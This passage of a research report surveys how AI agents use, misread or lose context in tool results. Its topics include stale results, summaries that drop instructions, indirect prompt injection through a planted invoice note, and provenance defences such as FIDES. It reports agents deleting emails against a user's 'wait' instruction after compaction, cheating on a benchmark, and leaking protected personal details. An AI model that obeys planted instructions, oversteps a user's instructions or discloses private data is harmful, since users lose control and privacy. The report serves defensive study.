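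Gemini 3 Flash's score fell the most, from 50.0% to 27.8%, but for an unrelated reason. The agent used all 24 allowed steps without answering in 80 of 158 runs with the index, compared with 33 with the pasted report. When it submitted a readable answer, it was right more than 90% of the time with either method.

To test whether answer options that differed only in the last digit drove the agents to their more precise files, the team gave GPT-5.4 the questions without options. It left the report unopened on 97 of 145 questions and read a file of its own every time. This had little effect on its score, because the grader accepted extra digits. Evidence substitution is therefore harmful only when the two outputs differ in a way that matters to the task, and a test with lenient scoring may not reveal it.

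It is unclear how far these results apply to agents that reason at length before answering. The team ran the Claude models without extended thinking and the GPT models without setting a reasoning effort. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

### Other comparisons of files and pasted text

The effect of files varies much more in other settings. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) gave agents 116 questions about long chat histories. The agents searched either for exact text or for passages with a similar meaning, and the harness either pasted the results into the agent's context or saved them to files. When agents searched for exact text, files lowered accuracy in nine of the ten pairings of model and harness and left it unchanged in the other, with an average loss of 11.3 points. When they searched by meaning, files raised accuracy in five pairings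 and lowered it in five, and the average barely changed.

The largest drop was for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness, from 93.1% to 55.2%. In a custom harness, the same model fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%, so a weakness in the model alone can't explain the drop. Sen and colleagues suggest that files turn reading a result into several steps, which some harnesses handle unreliably. They also suggest that files may help with searches by meaning, whose bulky results would otherwise crowd the context window. They didn't trace individual runs, so we don't know how often the agents left the files unopened.

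Most of the differences between files and pasted results are also smaller than the unexplained variation in the same data. With pasted results, Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code scored 55.2% in the first experiment and 81.9% in a second experiment with nominally the same setting. Of the 20 comparisons between files and pasted results, only the drop in Codex is larger than that 26.7-point gap.

McMillan (2026), in *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, had models write database queries after either receiving a description of the database's tables in the prompt or searching for it in files. Using files raised average accuracy by 2.7 points for five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and lowered it by 7.7 points for five open models. The open models' average is misleading, because Qwen3 32B lost 21.9 points and Llama 4 Maverick 13.9, while Kimi K2 and Llama 4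 Scout hardly changed.

These figures come from single runs, and the models that received the description in the prompt had no tools, so the comparison varied more than how the description was delivered. The agents were reading reference material rather than a tool result, and they had no file of their own to use in its place, so the experiment gave them little opportunity for evidence substitution.

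Files have a clearer advantage when the material can't fit in the context window. The description of 24 tables took about 6,000 tokens, so at the same rate 10,000 tables would take 2.5 million. McMillan found that Claude models could still locate the right tables among 10,000, once the files were divided by subject into groups of about 250 tables. The test did not measure whether the models could write correct queries with those tables.

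The agents that Fan and colleagues studied had already seen the results that the harness later moved to storage, so they had less reason to open them than an agent has to open a report it hasn't read. They retrieved a stored result about once in every two tasks when the context window held 32,000 tokens, and less than once in every hundred tasks when it held 128,000. The smallest model made nearly all of these retrievals. In the setting where it made the most, about four per task, it completed three fewer of the 89 tasks than when the harness permanently deleted old results.

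Pasting text into the context window doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it, either. In the hardest tests in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), a study of agents with long-term memory, the text retrieved for the agent contained the correct value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on that value in only 30.

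## Results that outlive their time or lose detail in summaries

An agent can get the right information from a tool and interpret it correctly, but still be misled by it later. The information may have become outdated, or the harness may have dropped a detail when it shortened the agent's history.

### Two facts of the same age

Suppose an agent looks up a company's share price and its chief executive's date of birth at 10:00, and a user asks about both at 13:00. The date of birth can't have changed, but the share price almost certainly has. If the price typically moves by 2% over a trading day of six and a half hours, and moves grow with the square root of time, it typically moves by 2% × √(3/6.5), or about 1.4%, in three hours. A price of $100 could easily have become $98.60 or $101.40.

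Whether that matters depends on the question. The old price is good enough to tell the user that the share is worth more than $50, but not to decide whether to sell at $100. An agent should repeat a call when the probability of a change that matters, multiplied by the harm of a stale answer, exceeds the cost of the call. If a lookup costs one cent and a wrong price costs the user $5, the agent should repeat the lookup whenever that probability is above 0.2%.

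To estimate the probability, the agent must know how old the result is. Without timestamps, its history looks the same ten seconds after the lookup as it does three hours later, so the result has lost its context by the criterion set out earlier. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *ChronoState*, using tasks such as deciding whether a stored result had expired. A small model chose the right action in 55% of cases without the elapsed time, and in 98.9% when trained with timestamps in its prompt. They recommend ordinary code over a language model for simple expiry checks.

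### Temporal blindness

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) calls an agent's failure to account for the time between messages "temporal blindness". Its dataset, TicToc, covers 76 scenarios. In 29 of them the information hardly ever changes (archival records, for example), in 25 it changes occasionally (reservations), and in 22 it can change within seconds or minutes (stock markets). GPT-4o wrote conversations modelled on handmade examples, and 1,864 of them passed automatic and human checks.

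Each conversation in TicToc ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling a tool again. The team set three time gaps before that question, which made 5,592 cases, and at least five people judged each one. The team kept the 3,016 cases with a clear verdict and left out the other 46%, where people were unsure or disagreed. In the cases it kept, people preferred a new call in 1,112 and a direct answer in 1,904.

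A model's score is the average of two rates: how often it calls a tool when people wanted a call, and how often it refrains when they didn't. A model that always calls or never calls scores 50%. The best of 18 models scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message.

These scores combine two opposite errors. An agent may rely on a stale result, such as by telling a user that a hotel room is free because it was free last week, or it may repeat a call needlessly, such as by looking up the radius of the Earth twice. Timestamps should have reduced both errors, but with them most models called tools more often whether or not the earlier result was likely to be stale. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, which suggests that they partly judged a result's age by the number of turns since it arrived.

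The reasoning of the Qwen3 models contained a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases. A general reminder that time had passed had little effect, and detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but few other models. Training on the human preferences worked much better. It sharply raised the scores of several open models on scenarios outside the training set, though Cheng and colleagues tried it only on models with at most 8 billion parameters.

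### An appointment that has passed

Nobody appears to have rerun TicToc on models from 2026. In the closest newer experiment, *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on invented conversations in Chinese. In one, a user books a health check for 6 May, and the agent's notes include instructions to fast and bring documents. On 5 June the user returns and asks how to plan the evening. The agent has a clock tool. It shouldn't help the user prepare for the appointment, which has passed, and it shouldn't assume that the user attended, because the record doesn't show whether they did.

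Four of the models called the clock in 105 of 112 such conversations. But 42 of the 92 scorable answers that followed a clock call still treated the appointment as upcoming. The team then supplied the date in other ways and compared matched conversations.

| What the harness supplied | Stale answers without it | Stale answers with it |
|---|---|---|
| The current date, in the user's request | 71 of 118 | 28 of 118 |
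| A completed clock call | 73 of 124 | 32 of 124 |
| A statement of whether the appointment date had passed | 73 of 123 | 0 of 123 |

Most of these errors occurred even though the model had noticed the date. In 116 of 346 answers, the model wrote in its reasoning that the appointment had passed but still told the user to prepare for it.

Cheng and colleagues had also tried stating the elapsed time, with little benefit. The two studies used different models and also gave them different information. An agent that knows a result is three hours old must still judge how fast such results go out of date, whereas Su and colleagues told the agent whether the result was out of date. A harness can do that for an appointment with a known date, but not for a share price.

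Even the statement that removed every stale answer had a drawback. Of 189 answers that followed it, 102 contained wording associated with a completed appointment, though this count includes hedged mentions.

The results also varied widely between models. After checking the clock, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave stale advice in 20 of 24 answers, while its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did so in none of 21. Newer models may have less of this problem, but they still find timing in general difficult. In *Words to World* (2026), Claude Opus 5 met every timing requirement in 10 of 15 smart-home tasks, though these tested scheduling and follow-up, not stale results. Agents may also act on an old result even when they can see its age. In *TRAP* (2026), an agent acted on a very old result in all ten trials when the result's age was hidden, and in six of ten when it was visible.

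### Masking and summarising

A result can also lose its context when the harness shortens the agent's history, even if the facts have not changed. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compares the two usual methods of shortening that history.

Observation masking replaces old tool results with short placeholders but keeps the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Before turn *t*, with a window of *M* turns, the harness masks the result of every turn *i* < *t* − *M*. With *M* = 10, the agent's context before turn 31 contains the results of turns 21 to 30 and placeholders for those of turns 1 to 20.

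Compaction replaces old turns with a summary. In the version that Lindenbauer and colleagues tested, it works like this:

1. The harness waits until 31 turns have accumulated since the last summary.
2. It gives a model the previous summary and the oldest 21 of those turns, and asks for a new summary.
3. It replaces that material with the new summary and keeps the latest ten turns in full.
4. After another 21 turns it repeats the process, so each new summary draws on the one before.

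Suppose an agent searches the first 200 lines of a 5,000-line log for errors. The harness could shorten the result in either way.

| Stage | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Original | Call: search lines 1–200 for errors. Result: no errors in the first 200 lines. |
| After masking | Call: search lines 1–200 for errors. Result: [old output removed]. |
| After one summary | Searched the start of the log and found no errors. |
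| After two summaries | Checked the log: no errors. |

Masking removes the finding, but the call still shows the scope of the search. The placeholder shows that a result is missing, so the agent can repeat the search. The second summary gives the finding without its scope, with no sign that 4,800 lines remain unread.

Suppose there was a 50% chance that the log contained one error, equally likely to be on any line. Finding no errors in the first 200 lines lowers that chance only to 49%, but an agent that reads "no errors" will probably treat it as zero.

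*KVMem* (2026) formally states the general problem that two different histories can produce the same summary. For example, an agent that searched 200 of 5,000 lines and one that searched all of them could end up with the same summary. The harness may still store the full history, but as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, the model no longer receives what the summary left out.

### Similar scores at half the cost

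Lindenbauer and colleagues ran both methods on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. Each cell gives the share of bugs that the agent fixed and the average cost per bug.

| Model | Full history | Masking | Compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
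| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Both methods roughly halved the cost in most cases, and masking did about as well as compaction despite being much simpler. The paper concludes that neither method significantly reduces the success rate, but its table marks both drops in the last row as significant.

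Summaries also made some runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise make an agent give up.

Masking depends on a suitable window size. A window of ten turns worked in one harness but hurt performance in another, which needed 58. The method also suits coding, where tool results made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn. Both methods kept the original task in context, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a summary replaces the instructions too.

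### What summaries leave out

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested whether summaries keep a task's rules. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The task sets three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. These rules appear only in the first message, and each compaction replaces that message and the rest of the history with a summary. A judge model checked which rules each summary still contained.

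The first summary lacked 0.92 of the three rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the models were prompted to include constraints that should persist. Once a summary omits a rule, the model can't recover it for later summaries. Part of the rise may reflect which models compacted most often, because some models' summaries lacked more rules than others'. Averaged over all compactions, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73 rules, those by GPT-5.4 lacked 1.76 and those by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51. The lost rules don't explain why some agents cheated, since the cheating began before the first compaction.

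The team also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summaries kept 81% of them. They dropped 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

Task scores barely reflected any of this. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000 made no measurable difference. Salle and colleagues explain that agents in these benchmarks can recover most of what they need from the files they have written, whereas a rule stated once in conversation isn't in any file. However, on PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine-learning research, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with the lowest compaction threshold and about 0.60 with thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above. Saving the whole history to a file before each compaction,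 and giving its location in the summary, didn't help any model and lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score of 0.38 to about 0.24.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary, but afterwards a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails in 30 of them. The summary had dropped the instruction to wait in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 where the instruction survived (8%). Restating it in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so losing the instruction wasn't the only cause.

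In a larger test, the team inserted instructions of this kind into long histories, and only 17% survived compaction on average. This is far below the 81% in the real coding sessions, but the tests differ. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller models, typically stated each instruction once at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material, and didn't count descriptions of the task itself, which summaries tend to keep. Instructions survived more often when the history was shorter, when they appeared near the end, or when the user called them important.

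Keeping the instructions out of the summary worked best. A small model read each user message and copied any standing instruction to a separate list, which the harness attached to every summary. The list retained 90% to 95% of the instructions. On questions with two possible answers, the share of compliant answers rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

That method reads only the user's messages, so it would not preserve a qualifier such as "in the first 200 lines", which comes from a tool. Neither paper counted how often summaries drop qualifiers from tool results. The coding sessions suggest the rate could be high, because these qualifiers resemble the instructions that summaries dropped most, in that the agent can continue without them, but less correctly.

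### Conclusions passed between agents

When one agent delegates work to another, it usually receives a conclusion without an account of how the other agent reached it. Suppose a coordinating agent asks a helper to check for duplicate invoices. The helper searches only this year's folder and replies, "No duplicate invoices." The coordinator doesn't know where the helper looked, so it will tend to assume that the search covered everything it asked for.

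The risk of such a gap grows with the number of helpers. If each of five helpers has a 10% chance of leaving part of its work unsearched without reporting it, the chance that at least one has done so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A helper may also send nothing back, as some workers did in the kernel-trace experiments described earlier.

The closest measurement comes from a single agent. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, built a harness that estimates when an agent has finished a subtask and then deletes most of the subtask's details, including the results of searches and file reads, but keeps a record of the tool calls. On 100 coding tasks, GPT-6 Luna made 9% more tool calls with this method because it had to retrieve deleted information, although the total cost still fell by about 6%. That agent could see from its old calls where it had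 already looked, but a coordinator that receives only a conclusion has no such record and may not know there is anything to retrieve.

### How much of a tool result agents use

There is still a strong case for shortening the history to save money. Rereading it at every call made up as much as 73% of the cost in the longest runs that Park and colleagues analysed, even with the discount providers give for text they have already processed. At the paper's prices for Claude Opus 5.5, adding a 10,000-token result to the history costs 5.5 cents, and keeping it there for 100 more calls costs another 22 cents.

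Much of that text appears to go unused. Park and colleagues examined tool results from benchmark runs and counted a line as used if the agent later referred to a value in it, such as a number or a file path, in its messages, commands or reasoning. By this measure, agents used 27% of the tokens in tool results. They used nothing from 36% of the results.

But an agent may need a line that it never refers to. An agent that reads 200 lines of a log and correctly concludes that they contain no errors might not mention a value from any of them. The measure would count all 200 as unused, although the conclusion depends on every one. An agent may also decide not to delete a record because a line identifies the system as the live ledger, without ever mentioning that line in its reasoning.

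The measure also counts a line as unused when the agent should have used it. If an agent overlooks a currency label and refunds the wrong amount, the label counts toward the unused 73%. The measure covers only what happened before the run ended, so it also counts a line as unused if the agent hadn't needed it yet but might have needed it to answer another question from the user.

A harness has to decide what to delete before the agent's later steps, so even a perfect measure of past use wouldn't show what is safe to remove. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this is extremely hard to predict, so when they shortened new results, they made only nearly lossless changes, such as removing extra whitespace and replacing repeated lines with pointers to earlier copies. These changes saved 14% of the tokens, far less than the 73% that seemed unused in hindsight. Combined with their other methods,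 including the riskier ones that delete old material, the changes reduced costs by 23% on average, while accuracy fell to 97% of its original level.

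## Losing track of where a result came from and who may use it

A result can reach the model complete and up to date, yet without a record of who wrote each part of it. Suppose the search tool in the invoice example also returns a payment status and a note:

`{"id": 4471, "amount": 1200, "age": 93, "status": "unpaid", "note": "..."}`

The status comes from the ledger and is good evidence about the invoice. The note is a claim by an outsider, the customer, who typed it into a web form. The company's instruction to cancel unpaid invoices more than 90 days old appears earlier in the context window, and only that instruction has authority over what the agent does.

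The harness stores these texts separately at first. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the harness keeps a list of messages, each marked with a role such as system, user or tool, then joins the list into a single string for the model to read. The role markers can remain in that string, but only as text, and no software forces the model to follow them. Each marker also covers a whole message, so it doesn't distinguish the ledger's status from the customer's note, which arrive in the same tool message.

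### An instruction in the note field

The customer could phrase the note as an order to the agent, such as to record the invoice as paid. This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material a tool will return, hoping the model will treat it as an instruction. The attacker needs no direct contact with the agent. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, calls this the basic failure at the boundary between agents and tools. The harm depends on the agent's other tools. An agent that can only read invoices might give a wrong answer, but one that can also send email could disclose confidential records.

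The agent should probably obey the same note if it came from the finance director. Under this report's criterion, the result has lost its context if nothing in the delivered text identifies the author. If the field is called `customer_note`, the text provides that context, and obeying the note is the model's own mistake.

Telling the agent to ignore all notes wouldn't solve the problem, because an honest customer may write that they paid last week, and the agent should then look for the payment. The agent has to use the note as evidence without following instructions in it. A request to send future invoices to a new address is harder to handle because it is partly evidence and partly an instruction.

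### Honest results that are wrong

A tool can also mislead an agent without any tampering. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers multiple-choice questions about images, using tools for tasks such as reading text and detecting objects. They made the agent choose an answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The tool's output changed the agent's answer from wrong to right in 11.8% of calls and from right to wrong in 9.9%.

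Liu and colleagues had a vision-language model compare a sample of outputs with the images to see whether faulty output was to blame. In 309 cases, the agent's earlier answer had been right and the model judged the output wrong. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these (13.9%). Two runs of this annotation disagreed on 35% of the sample about whether an output was checkable or correct, so Liu and colleagues treat the 13.9% as a rough estimate.

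The agent deferred to the tool far more often in a controlled test that replaced a detector's output with invented text about objects known to be in the picture. It put the probability that an object was visible at 99.3% when the text listed the object as detected, but at 14.2% when the text listed it as not detected. Prompting the agent to distrust outputs that contradicted the image raised the lower figure only to 46.1%. The effect may be larger here because the false text directly contradicted the right answer, whereas many of the 309 wrong outputs may have had little bearing on the question.

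Deferring to a tool makes sense when the tool is right more often than the agent would be alone, as with the payment-status check described earlier. But a bare "no object detected" doesn't indicate how often the tool is wrong.

Knowing the source wouldn't have prevented these errors, since a detector is a legitimate source for this kind of question. Liu and colleagues instead trained a small classifier to skip tool calls that seemed unlikely to help. It cut token use to 64–69% of the original while average accuracy held steady. The classifier decides before the tool runs, so the agent sees fewer wrong outputs, but the classifier can't check whether an output is wrong.

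### Labels that follow the data

Provenance-based defences against planted instructions record where each value came from and restrict what the agent may do with it. Costa and colleagues built a system called FIDES, which does this in three steps:

1. **Label each value.** When a tool returns data, the harness marks each value as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it.
2. **Carry the labels forward.** Anything the agent derives from several values is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all of them may read it. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.
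3. **Check before acting.** Before a consequential tool runs, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. For example, the policy may require that only trusted data influenced the decision to act, and that everyone who will receive a message may read its contents.

The model takes no part in the check, so clever wording in a note can't get past it. But once the agent reads a single untrusted note, everything it does afterwards is labelled as depending on untrusted text, and the check blocks every consequential action.

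FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted values from the agent. For invoice 4471, the harness would show the ledger's fields and replace the note with a placeholder, such as `#note_1`. The agent can use the placeholder to forward the note to a colleague without reading it. To check whether the note disputes the invoice, the agent queries a second model that has no tools, and the harness accepts only "yes" or "no" as the answer. A policy can allow the agent to act on that answer, because a yes or no can hardly contain an instruction.

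The customer can still try to make the second model answer wrongly. A false "yes" does little damage if it only puts the cancellation on hold. But the policy should not let a "yes" trigger a refund, because one false answer would be enough to lose the money.

CaMeL, another system from 2025, separates control flow (which steps the agent takes) from data flow (the values it uses in them) and limits how outside data can influence the agent, according to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026). *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that both CaMeL and FIDES implement Willison's 2023 "Dual LLM" pattern, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans. The FIDES team works at Microsoft, which has since released FIDES as part of its Agent Framework.

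### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 planted instructions succeeded. Hiding untrusted values reduced this to 21, and adding the policy check reduced it to zero.

The count of zero has two limitations. The team marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company labelling its own data won't know in advance where attacks will appear. The team also didn't count attacks that only altered the text of an answer, or actions that the policy allowed, so planted text could still distort a summary.

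The next table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it. "Labels only" means labels and checks without hiding.

| Setting | No defence | Labels only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

FIDES lost 34 points on average compared with no defence. About 24 came from the hiding, because GPT-4o often confused the placeholders or made unnecessary calls, and about 10 came from the checks. A better model should reduce the loss from hiding more than the loss from the checks. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, up from 41% with GPT-4o. Both models are now old, so the loss may be smaller with current models.

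Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, report a loss of at most three points with a different design, tested on eight benchmarks. Just before each tool call, PACE traces which data influenced it and checks whether the user's request authorised its effects. The authorisation check accounted for most of the security gain. The small loss comes with a weaker guarantee, because the tested version could restore calls that the tracing had blocked, and the full proof requires those calls to stay blocked. PACE also recognises protected data partly by searching for exact copies and a fixed set of encodings, which misses paraphrases and translations.

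### Cases that labels can't settle

Some tasks require the agent to follow instructions from an outside source. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed involved reading a file and following the instructions in it. The labels alone don't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that authenticated sources, such as signed documentation, could justify looser restrictions, but that only helps if the sender signs its documents. The paper also warns of "label explosion", in which values accumulate so many labels that the labels are no longer useful for telling them apart.

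Labels can also allow an agent to act on poor grounds. One banking task was to change the user's password if a recent transaction looked suspicious. The agent saw the dates and amounts, which were trusted, but not the descriptions, which FIDES had hidden. It decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without looking at the description. This broke no rule because only trusted data had influenced the decision, and the benchmark counted it as a success.

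An agent's choice of action can reveal information too. If it emails the legal department only when a customer threatens to sue, anyone who sees that it sent an email can guess why. FIDES doesn't prevent this. Costa and colleagues argue that full protection would forbid almost any visible action after the agent had read something secret. *SPA* (2026) goes further than FIDES by applying the labels of the data in a condition to every action that depends on that condition. This probably blocks more actions, since SPA can reject a call because of a single insufficiently trusted input.

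### Tracing an action back to its evidence

A proposed action can involve only trusted data and still not be what the user wanted. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, therefore start from the action and look for evidence that supports it. Their system, ProvenanceGuard, checks three things before a tool changes anything:

1. **Does the tool serve the request?** If the user asks the agent to request $30 from Daniel, a call that sends him $30 fails.
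2. **Does each value follow from the context?** A payment of $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month. A payment of $300 fails if the user wrote $30.
3. **Is there only one reasonable interpretation?** "Handle this payment request" could mean paying it or declining it, so the agent should ask. The model that makes this check doesn't see the proposed action, which stops it from merely finding reasons to approve it.

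Language models perform most of these checks, unlike the policy check in FIDES. The team compared ProvenanceGuard with a simpler guard that uses a single prompt to get a verdict from a model. The figures are averages over eleven models.

| Outcome | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs missed, incomplete requests | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Faulty runs missed, office tasks | 32.4% | 18.7% |
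| Correct runs stopped, incomplete requests | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs stopped, office tasks | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The third row covers only 34 runs, too few to show whether ProvenanceGuard stops more correct runs. The strongest models gained less on office tasks. With GPT-5, ProvenanceGuard missed more faulty runs than the single prompt did (7.4% instead of 2.3%), but it also stopped far fewer successful runs (13.2% instead of 45.2%).

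Even the better rates could mean many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 office tasks go wrong. At the rates in the table, ProvenanceGuard would catch about 41 of them and stop about 124 of the other 950, so only a quarter of its interventions would be justified. With the single prompt, the figure would be about a tenth. Some of the false alarms may be reasonable interventions, because the benchmark counts a run as successful even if the request was ambiguous and the agent guessed correctly. ProvenanceGuard made 3.6 model calls per case on average and cost 1.1 cents, compared with 0.3 cents for the single prompt.

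ProvenanceGuard doesn't examine text that the agent composes, such as the body of an email. It also treats anything in an earlier tool result as possible evidence, whoever wrote it. If the agent is paying a supplier and takes the account number from a stranger's note, the number could pass the second check because it appears in the context. FIDES would mark that number as untrusted, so the two approaches address different problems.

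### Permission to use what a tool returns

An agent can know who wrote a piece of information without knowing who may receive it. Suppose the customer's note truthfully explains that they paid late because they were in hospital. The accounts department needs to know this, but the agent shouldn't repeat it in a weekly update to the sales team.

Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity explains why. It treats privacy as information flowing appropriately for its setting, rather than as secrecy or control (*Say Something Else*, 2026). *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five features of each flow, all of which must fit the setting's norms.

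| Feature | The customer's note | The agent's update |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The customer | The customer |
| Sender | The customer | The agent |
| Recipient | Accounts department | Sales team |
| Type of information | Health | Health |
| Condition of sharing | In confidence, to explain a late payment | As part of a routine report |

The subject and the type of information stay the same, but the recipient and the condition change, and the second flow breaks the norms of the first. This can also happen with information less sensitive than a hospital stay. In an example from *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a postal address is appropriate to share when arranging a delivery but not when requesting product support.

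A list of permitted readers, as in FIDES, solves only part of this problem. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) includes scenarios in which the recipient could properly receive the information in another setting but not in the current one. For example, a company nurse may need an employee's medical history during an appointment, but not while organising the office party. A list that includes the nurse would allow access in both cases.

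### A background check in a status email

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents respect such norms. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks an agent to email an engineering manager an update on job applicants. The agent has to read a review packet in Google Docs and related emails in Gmail. The material it needs includes a background-check note, which records that one applicant disclosed a misdemeanour from 2017. The manager is allowed to see the applicants' hiring status and qualifications but not that record, which an agent running GPT-6 Astra included in the email.

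The coordinator made this mistake more likely by asking for the source's own wording on anything that affected a candidate's standing, which could seem to include a criminal record. Guo and colleagues wrote their requests to create this kind of pressure without explicitly asking for protected information. They also didn't give the agents the rules used to judge them, so the agents had to infer what was appropriate from people's roles and the purpose of the task.

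Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least one protected item in 32.5% of the 936 tasks, the lowest rate among the twelve agents tested. Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's Agent Development Kit had the highest rate, at 94.4%. The team kept only tasks in which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked something, so these rates are useful for comparing agents but don't show how often agents leak in ordinary use. All twelve agents completed at least 93% of the tasks, so the leaks didn't come from a general inability to do the work. The harness also mattered, because Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw instead of Claude Code.

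The agent also tended to leak repeatedly in the same tasks. If Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had an independent 32.5% chance of leaking on each attempt, it would leak at least once in five attempts on 86% of tasks (1 − 0.675⁵). It actually did so on 46%. Checking one run of a task is therefore more useful than it would be if leaks were random, though it still misses some.

Agents were much better at protecting information that is sensitive almost anywhere than information whose sensitivity depends on the setting. On average they leaked 17.1% of credit-card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. A simple filter could catch a card number by its format, but it couldn't tell whether a particular colleague should see someone's travel plans.

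People don't always agree on such cases either. A human annotator reviewed a sample of 157 items that the benchmark marked as protected and agreed with 94.3% of those labels, but thought, for example, that hotel staff could reasonably receive some of a guest's preferences. The 84.7% may therefore include some disclosures that many guests would welcome.

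## What agents do when told that evidence is missing

A tool can restore lost context by reporting that it found nothing reliable, but this helps only if the agent then behaves differently. In the chemistry experiments, naming the authoritative file changed what agents did. Agents respond much less consistently to a message that evidence is missing.

### A search tool that refuses

Search tools usually return their best matches even when none of them answers the query, so a failed search looks like a successful one. *Search Engines Never Say No* tested what happens when the tool refuses instead. Agents used a keyword search over 21 million Wikipedia passages to answer 257 questions from Natural Questions and 300 from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two articles. The experimenters ran each question once with the full index and once after deleting the supporting articles and any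 other passage that contained the answer. In the second case, they wanted the agent to abstain by answering "unknown".

Because the experimenters knew which questions had no answer in the index, they could make the tool refuse exactly when it should. They compared five replies with the normal tool. They also tried telling agents in the system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives before its task) to answer "unknown" if the results contained no supporting evidence. The table shows how often agents abstained on the unanswerable questions, averaged over the two datasets.

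| What the agent received | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal passages | 23% | 28% | 1% |
| Normal passages, with the instruction in the system prompt | 30% | 36% | 17% |
| Normal passages below a low-confidence warning | 29% | 29% | 2% |
| An empty list | 95% | 48% | 3% (Sonnet only) |
| A bare code for "no result" | 94% | 50% | 3% |
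| The code and an explanation | 97% | 57% | 3% |
| The code, an explanation and advice | 98% | 81% | 6% |

The agents were told that the search had found nothing reliable and that the index might lack the information. They were advised to try a different query or answer "unknown".

Across the two Qwen models and Haiku, the explained refusal raised abstention from 24.4% to 83.7% and cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. Most of this gain came from removing the irrelevant passages rather than from telling the agents that evidence was missing. An empty list with no message raised average abstention to 79.4%, while a warning above the usual passages raised it only to 29.2%. With the normal tool, 65% of wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage, and the warning left those passages in place.

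The wording of the refusal affected Haiku more than the Qwen models, which nearly always abstained once the passages were gone. Haiku's averages also hide a large difference between the datasets. With the explained refusal, it abstained on 80% of HotpotQA questions but only 34% of those from Natural Questions.

An empty list may work less well outside this experiment, because an agent can mistake it for the answer to some questions. An agent asked how many people hold a certain job can take an empty list to mean zero and report that no such people exist, as agents in the people-search tests did. An agent asked who directed a film can't mistake an empty list for the answer.

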